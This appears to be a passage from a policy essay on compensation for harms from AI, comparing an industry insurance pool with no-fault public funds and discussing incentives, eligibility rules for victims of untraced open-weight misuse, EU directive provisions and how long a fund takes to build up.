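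Suppose ten AI companies formed such a pool and each promised to pay up to €2 billion after an accident. The pool could pay for a €1 billion loss that would ruin a small developer, but it would cover only a fifth of a €100 billion loss. Each company would also have a reason to watch the others, since it would have to help pay for their mistakes.

However, sharing the cost weakens each company's reason to be careful. If every member pays a tenth of each loss, a developer that spends €2 million on a precaution that prevents €4 million in losses gets back only €400,000. The pool would have to charge careless members more, or reclaim money from members that had been negligent. Victims would still not have to wait for a court to decide whether a member had been negligent.

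A fund can also pay people harmed by open-weight models when nobody can trace the user, but it needs a workable rule for who qualifies. The vaccine table relies on medical records and a known date of vaccination. Someone who loses access to medical care after a cyberattack usually can't know whether the attackers used AI. A fund could avoid this problem by covering serious attacks on essential services whether or not the attackers used AI, much as unemployment insurance pays people regardless of why they lost their jobs. AI companies would reasonably object to paying for attacks that didn't involve AI, so taxpayers would have to contribute.

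The directive allows but doesn't require countries to set up compensation schemes, preferably without public money, for cases in which nobody is liable or the liable company is bankrupt. The provision covers only damage from defective products, so a government that wants to help victims of an unidentified AI attack would have to design a broader scheme.

The fund would also have to start collecting early. A fund that collects €500 million a year needs 20 years to save €10 billion, if we ignore interest. A nuclear-style pool can promise that sum from its first day, but it can pay only if its members still have the money after an accident.
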